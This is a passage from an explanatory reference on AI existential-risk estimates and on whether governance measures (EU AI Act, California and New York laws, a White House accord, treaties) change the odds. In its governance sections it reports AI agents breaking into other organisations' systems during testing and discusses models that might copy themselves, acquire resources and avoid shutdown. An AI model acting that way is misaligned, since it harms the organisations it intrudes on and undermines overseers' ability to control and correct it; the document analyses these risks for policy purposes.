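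AI has also not reached the level the higher forecast assumes. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 5% of the novices using AI models completed the core tasks. If the chance of AI reaching the assumed level soon were only one in ten, the safeguards would reduce epidemic risk by an expected 0.8 points or so instead of 7.9, not counting any help they give against weaker models.

### When AI acts through a risk factor

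AI could also raise the danger indirectly. Let *X* be an existential catastrophe this century and *F* a lasting breakdown of cooperation between the United States and China, which an AI arms race could make more likely. P(X | F) is the probability of the catastrophe if the breakdown happens. The total is:

P(X) = P(F) × P(X | F) + P(not F) × P(X | not F)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the catastrophe has a 2% chance if cooperation breaks down and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A treaty on AI cuts the chance of a breakdown from 50% to 30%:

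- without the treaty, 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%
- with the treaty, 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.3%

The gain of 0.2 points is more than twice the larger of the two biological results. A measure that doesn't deal with weapons could therefore matter more for survival than one aimed directly at them. These numbers are invented, though, so they aren't evidence that any real measure does.

The gain equals the fall in P(F) multiplied by the difference that F makes to the risk. A fall of 20 points is a lot to expect from one treaty. If the treaty lowered the chance of a breakdown by only one point, the gain would be 0.01 points.

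The formula also holds when F accompanies the danger without causing it. For example, a dispute over Taiwan might end cooperation and, separately, make nuclear war more likely. Countries that broke off cooperation would then face more danger on average, but an AI treaty that restored some cooperation would leave the dispute and its danger unchanged. Using the formula to predict a policy's effect therefore requires evidence that changing F would change X.

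Adding this gain to the biological one would also be wrong, because the sum could count the same catastrophe twice. Some of the extra danger after a breakdown comes from pandemics that the two countries no longer fight together.

### Errors in combining probabilities

Links on the same path often fail together. Suppose that three defences against a false nuclear alarm each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis, and that each defence fails 90% of the time during a crisis and about 6% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together about 3.7% of the time, which is about 37 times as often. Multiplying the numbers gives the right answer only if each one is the probability of a link given that all the earlier ones have happened.

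A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of 11%, and twenty give 1.2%. Sometimes the steps are separate obstacles, but often someone has split one obstacle into several, such as finding a supplier, placing an order and receiving the parcel, and lowered the total for each. Someone who has found a supplier and placed an order will very probably receive the parcel, so the probability of that last step should be close to 100%. One check is to merge two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one, and if the total rises sharply, the original list was misleading.

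An estimate for one detailed route to catastrophe also understates the overall risk, because it leaves out the other routes. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The same applies within a single link, since an attacker turned away by one DNA supplier can try another.

Medians cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that three experts each estimate two links, and that a path needs both.

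| Expert | First link | Second link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 0.8% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, although two of the three experts put the whole path below 1%. The discrepancy is visible here because each expert answered both questions. If biologists estimate one link and historians another, nobody has estimated the whole path, and the product may not match anyone's view.

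Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He prefers to show the whole range of possible risks, arguing that a single average hides too much when the uncertainty about each link spans several orders of magnitude. If we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 10% and one where it is 0.001%, the average is about 5%, although the risk isn't close to that in either world. Someone deciding today still has to use 5%, since it is the chance of catastrophe given what they know. But the range shows how valuable it would be to find out which world we live in.

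### Published estimates and what they measure

Most published estimates give a probability for the final outcome without estimating each link. They are hard to compare because they differ in which event they cover, by what date, and how they treat misuse.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, asked only about such an outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and can't be more likely than all of them combined, so the higher figure must come from either the wording or the mix of respondents.

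The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more careful. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022, in a four-stage process that rewarded accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

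These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's totals for all causes. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger himself recalls 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but earlier in the interview he gives the same two numbers for extinction from any cause.

Among the 22 people in Karger's later project, those worried about AI put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups expected powerful AI to exist by then, the worried group with 88% probability and the sceptics with 90%. They also largely agreed about a wider group of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

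In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 10%. He estimated the risk from engineered pandemics separately, at about 3%, and that figure would probably cover a pathogen that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware.

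| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Not excluded |
| AI researchers, other wording (2023) | The same, through inability to control AI | No date | 10% | Excluded |
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% | Not separated |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | Not separated |
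| Later project, worried group | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 25% | Not separated |
| Later project, sceptics | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.1% | Not separated |
| Later project, both groups | Extinction, or loss of half the population and much wellbeing | Next 1,000 years | 40% and 30% | Included |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next century | 10% | Mostly elsewhere |
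| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | Not separated |

None of these estimates is for the misuse of generative AI alone, so an advocate who quotes Hubinger's 10% in support of a law against deepfakes or malicious code is misapplying it. The time frames matter as much, because Hubinger's 10% for one decade is far more alarming than Ord's 10% for a century.

### Survival stories

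In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI, rather than how AI could destroy it. They think critics too easily dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, when the critics' own expectation of survival may rest on equally speculative assumptions.

They name four stories, each with its own difficulty. In a technical plateau, science never produces an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, which would require recent progress to stop despite the talent and money behind it. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would lead to such an AI. The ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years, even though every country would have a reason to break it. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, even though they may compete with people for resources. In the oversight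 story, people reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy humanity, but detection has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds:

P(destruction) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 failed)

This accounts for the dependence between layers, provided that people estimate each layer's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives if one lands heads. They work through several imaginary sets of opinions.

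| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper says the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times higher, but it is only about three times the pessimist's. If each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, the chance of destruction runs from 32% to 81%. The paper incorrectly gives the lower figure as 24%.

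Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the chance that one plateau or the other occurs is at most 80%, powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of appearing. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working. They think the problems they describe make that much confidence hard to justify.

The 5% figure covers a few thousand years, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2100. The figure includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out a future in which AI holds political power but people still run their private lives, which some readers would count as lasting oppression.

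The number of layers also affects the result. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, three layers give a 12.5% risk and six give 1.6%. An optimist can therefore lower the estimated risk by dividing survival into more stories, just as a sceptic can by dividing an attack into more steps. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other survival stories may exist, and leave readers to add them.

Misuse doesn't fit the model well. The model includes terrorists with powerful AI as one route to destruction, and a technical plateau would block that route. But the alignment layer would stop a terrorist only if the AI system had no destructive aims of its own and also refused the terrorist's orders. Users can remove those refusals from open-weight AI models.

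Accumulating harm is another difficulty. Vredenburgh points out that a technical plateau wouldn't make humanity safe if ordinary AI in banks, ministries and armies had already left society fragile. We could then no longer assume that any one layer is enough. She would also widen the original definition to include a world in which AI took so many resources that human lives were barely worth living.

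### The objection that forecasters have no special knowledge

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay with a new introduction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They think the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They object specifically to estimates of extinction from AI, where they say numbers make vague fears look more precise than they are. They don't accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels on AI.

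They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer can use records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a rate. An astronomer can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one because impacts follow known physics, but no comparable theory covers AI and the governments that regulate it. The remaining option is personal judgement, and the original essay says that forecasters of AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches better than anyone else's.

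Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, can't establish skill at judging very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule barely penalises such overestimates but gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk has a reason to guess high.

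Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety or take up forecasting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

The objection is convincing against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement. But a government can't avoid the question by refusing to use a number. Whether it lets companies train larger models or stops them, it is acting on an assumption about whether the risk is low enough to accept. Karger argues that people in policy debates already make such assumptions without stating them, and that a written probability lets others see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast when they say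 that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on the original essay, a reader objected that nobody can be confident in that forecast if nobody can estimate the risk.

They reply in advance that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a sound principle for ordinary laws, but it is harder to apply when waiting for proof might make the harm irreversible. They themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

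The objection is also weaker for the early links than for the last one. Forecasters predicted the results of the novice laboratory trial, and the trial showed whose predictions were closest. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results and each other's answers. In Karger's project on extinction, by contrast, people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments and hardly changed their estimates. The best short-term question they could find was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. An adviser can therefore give some weight to the 1.25% in the biological calculation and almost none to the one in 100 that follows it.

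Another reader of the essay noticed that AI risk has no natural baseline, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of selling them, so every estimate of extinction risk includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Two people with the same view of the technology can give very different numbers if only one of them expects a treaty.

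### Decisions that do not depend on a trusted number

Some measures are worthwhile even if the risk to humanity's survival is zero. In the biological calculation, safeguards and screening lowered the risk of an epidemic that would kill at least 100,000 people by 7.9 percentage points. That prevents at least 7,900 expected deaths over ten years, or 790 if there is only a one in ten chance that AI reaches the assumed level. Suppose the measures cost $1 billion over the decade and a government will spend up to $10 million to save a life. They would then need to save 100 lives to justify their cost, so they would be worthwhile even if the experts had overestimated the benefit nearly eightfold.

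Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their confidence added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. People may agree on such measures more easily than the debate suggests. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found that people who expect very rapid progress and people who see AI as a normal technology share many near-term policy priorities.

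A worldwide halt to training is a harder case because it would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as dangers, and enforcing it would be costly. The strong optimist, at 0.01%, would probably oppose it, while the pessimist, at 66%, would probably support it. Calculation cannot settle their disagreement while the inputs remain guesses.

They could still agree in advance on what evidence would change their policy. Karger's groups considered what would happen if an independent body such as METR found that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would also become more worried. A legislature could decide now how it would respond to such a finding, even if its members disagree about whether one will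 ever come.

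## Judging whether governance changes the odds

Deciding in advance how to respond to a danger helps only if the response would make catastrophe less likely. A measure may fail because it addresses the wrong problem, doesn't apply to the people who cause the danger, or requires only what companies already do.

### Five questions to ask about a measure

The following questions are this reference's own test of whether a measure changes humanity's chances of survival.

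1. What exactly would someone have to do?
2. Which link on a path to catastrophe would this affect?
3. Who has to comply, and who doesn't?
4. What happens to those who refuse?
5. What would have happened without the measure?

The last question is easy to forget. Consider a law that makes developers block dangerous biological advice. Its effect is roughly:

share of the danger removed = coverage × (compliance with the law − compliance without it) × effectiveness

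Suppose, with invented figures, that the law covers developers responsible for 80% of the danger, that 90% of them comply, and that blocking halves the danger from a model. If none of them would have blocked voluntarily, the law removes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36% of the danger. If 60% would have blocked anyway, the law changes what only 30% do, and it removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. The law would still have some value as insurance, since companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive.

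| Measure, and its status in early December 2026 | Link it affects | Who must comply | If they refuse | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles, such as the Dumfries House Principles (agreed in 2026) | None in particular | Nobody | Criticism | Probably much the same |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026, no fines yet) | Safeguards, security and incident reports | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access | Leading developers would still test, but could choose what to report |
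| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the largest | Up to $1 million per violation | Most of the largest would still publish plans |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | The same | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | California's law would still cover much of this |
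| Illinois' rules on AI in employment (in force since January 2026) | None; they concern discrimination | Employers in Illinois | Civil rights complaints and damages | Older discrimination law would cover part of this |
| White House accord (signed in September 2026, first deadlines at the end of December) | Control over what models can access | Six companies, voluntarily | No legal penalty | Some of the controls would exist anyway |
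| Company safety policies (in use, but open to revision) | Safeguards before and during release | The company that wrote the policy | Criticism, or a rewritten policy | Safeguards would depend on case-by-case decisions |

### Why principles alone change little

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, is the best-known case against relying on principles. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's choices. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

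Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a duty to put it first, while AI developers work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users. Medicine's long professional history has given doctors detailed standards of good practice. Medicine also has tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and consent procedures. Doctors who break the rules can lose the right to practise, while AI developers who ignore a principle of fairness usually face no similar penalty. Two companies can also endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it.

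Some principles have since become law, including the idea that people should consent to the use of their likeness. A European Union ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop such apps from spreading. The maximum fine is more than twice the one for breaking the duties on systemic risk, although non-consensual sexual images are much further from threatening human survival.

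Principles can also lead to rules. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If governments adopted his condition, companies that rejected the call would face a penalty for the first time, because they would be kept out of the market.

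### What European law can enforce

Among European rules, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk have the clearest connection to survival. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

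The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. The Commission faced a harder test after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. It questioned both companies and, KultureGeek reports, received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

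Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters for survival because a company could lose control of a model before offering it to anyone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the Act sufficient for such cases, but nobody has tested that view in court.

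### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither law gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous model, so the laws affect survival mainly by helping others notice a problem in time.

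California's $1 million fine is also small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour, whereas a European fine of 3% of sales would cost it $600 million. California's fine could still matter if it brought bad publicity or helped someone win a lawsuit. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

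The Illinois rules bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and require them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The rules may greatly help a rejected applicant, but they don't affect any of the paths to catastrophe.

A federal law could go further. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million. Most bills introduced in Congress never become law.

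Five days later, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

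The accord addresses loss of control, since the promised controls should stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. But a company can miss every deadline without breaking a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. For now, readers can best judge the accord by who the auditors are, what they can examine and whether anyone publishes their findings.

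### Policies that companies can rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. CoinGeek reports that the campaign for international limits on AI cites such policies as evidence that limits are workable. The policies do show that a company can define a dangerous capability and test for it. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its policy to avoid slowing development. The company dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

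Anthropic was therefore making a new decision, not meeting an obligation under that old pledge, when it announced in November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. A delay could be just as useful either way, but outsiders can't plan on one that depends on what a company's managers think at the time.

*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) cites research that companies keep their voluntary promises only about 52% of the time. The figure appears to come from a study of companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which scored only what companies had disclosed publicly. It would have missed any promises they kept without disclosing it, so the figure is better evidence that outsiders can't verify the promises than that companies break half of them.

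### Whether a warning shot leads to action

Some people expect visible harm from AI to provoke action that prevents something worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, called one of the summer's attacks a "warning shot" and urged the US government to act before a preventable disaster. If such warnings work, an estimate that only extends today's harms into the future will be too pessimistic.

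The speed at which states agree on new rules after a disaster has varied widely. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a treaty that requires early notice of accidents whose fallout could cross borders. After Covid-19 appeared, states took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed a central part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

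Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and that there is a 60% chance of a smaller, visible incident first. If 30% of such incidents lead to effective action and that action halves the risk, the reduction is:

10% × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points

Warnings would then lower the risk from 10% to 9.1%. They would help less against a new pathogen that spread worldwide on its first release. Repeated incidents can also make people complacent. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals on several space shuttle flights, but the damage came to seem acceptable because those shuttles landed safely. In 1986, a seal failure destroyed Challenger.

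The responses of 2026 give a first indication of what happens with AI.

| Response | What it amounted to | Enforceable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | AI company employees asked for the means to slow development | No |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | The company stopped some of its own training | No; it decided when to restart |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls and audits | No |
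| US-China incident channel, September | A way for two governments to talk | No limit on either country's AI |
| Scientists' letter, October | A proposal for an international body | No |
| EU requests for information, October | Questions about possible breaches of existing law | Yes, through fines, if the Commission establishes a breach |

The employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", said the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Information Age reports. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party, but didn't want a pause. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to another, so a shared mechanism could have more effect than a single company's restraint.

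OpenAI has changed its behaviour by pausing some of its work. Axios reported in August that the company had suspended some training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. But by December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses don't seem to have stopped development for long. The Trump administration blocked the release of an Anthropic model, which shows that a government can intervene too, though a single decision doesn't set a rule for later models.

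In the October letter, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that such models should at first have no connection to outside networks and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release, but the board remains an idea.

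Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Even if he is right about the cause, the proposed standards might still help. Aviation regulators, for example, respond to engineering failures that don't threaten humanity.

The channel between Washington and Beijing, which Axios reported in September, resembles the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. That line gave leaders a faster way to explain themselves, but it did not limit their weapons.

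The European action is the only enforceable response in the table, and it relies on a law that the EU adopted in 2024, before any of these incidents. Warnings may therefore have the most effect where someone already has the power to act on them. That is a reason for legislators to create such powers early, even if they expect to use them rarely.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons, and abilities, such as AI systems copying themselves without human involvement. Jackson reports that the group wanted the limits to be verifiable and suggested an eventual binding treaty.

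In early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not reached such an agreement and were not close to completing one. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for red lines in September, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). In a speech to the General Assembly that month, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

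On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, ended a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he wants independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Even if states kept to his timetable, the framework would arrive almost a year after the red lines deadline. A UN envoy said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, though Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) could easily give readers the impression of something firmer. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments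 from Washington or Beijing.

Talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control went little better. Two days before the summit, states meeting in Geneva agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding limits. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiating firm rules and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

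Efforts to govern AI have had partial successes. HeadTopics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country accepted inspections. Europe's bans, such as the one on sexual images, are binding but apply only in the EU. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, a treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exclude activities that protect their national security. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which includes the treaty in its review, notes that many researchers consider existing efforts insufficient, since advanced AI faces less oversight than other high-risk industries.

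### The Biological Weapons Convention and its secret breach

Even an agreed red line may fail if nobody can check compliance. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

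The Soviet Union was one of those five, and one of the three governments chosen to hold the treaty's official documents. It broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it employed more than 30,000 people. The wider Soviet programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and kept developing smallpox as a weapon after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

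In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but nobody could force the Soviet government to admit inspectors, and it blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible.

The most important evidence about the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described work that Western intelligence agencies had badly underestimated. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

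The convention changed less than its members had hoped. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and because nobody verified compliance, they had little reason to think otherwise.

The Biological Weapons Convention has still been of some use. Hardly any government now claims a right to have biological weapons, and members must outlaw them at home, which allows police to arrest someone before an attack. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could object to inspections of their models on the same grounds.

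Training a leading model may be easier to detect than making a pathogen. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, while a pathogen can be grown in a small fermenter inside an ordinary building. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted would take advantage of this by concentrating AI chips in monitored facilities. But inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and they would not see a criminal running a downloaded model on a few machines. A halt to large-scale training therefore looks easier to verify than a ban on misuse. Pasechnik's part in exposing Biopreparat suggests that protecting whistleblowers could help detect violations of either.

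### Restricting access or building resilience

Restriction keeps a dangerous capability away from people who might misuse it, while resilience limits the damage if they get it anyway. Blocking the release of an AI model is a restriction. So is screening DNA orders, though it applies to materials instead of models. Vaccines, clean indoor air and spare transformers for the power grid provide resilience.

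Restriction can be much cheaper than resilience if it works, because nobody has to develop a vaccine for a pandemic that never starts. But resilience also protects against natural disasters and attackers nobody has identified. Resilience is unequal between countries. HeadTopics cites a World Bank report that counts 500 teams for handling cyber incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

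Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the Bridgetown summit, makes a simple case for resilience. Berliner Zeitung reports that she wants a government that buys an AI system to have the right to switch it off. This would not require Barbados to influence how an American company trains its models.

### AI as a normal technology, and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument for putting resilience first. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides summarising the argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the development of useful products and their spread through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise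 their buildings and work.

Early use of AI seems to support him. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI in the survey he cites, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays gradual, institutions will have time to find and correct problems.

Narayanan also thinks that restricting AI to a few trusted groups would make catastrophic risks worse. Society would have less practice with weaker versions, so a dangerous capability would be a more sudden shock when it spread. Many proposed defences against superintelligence would also concentrate power in companies and governments. He would strengthen the free press and fair labour markets, which he thinks also protect against catastrophe.

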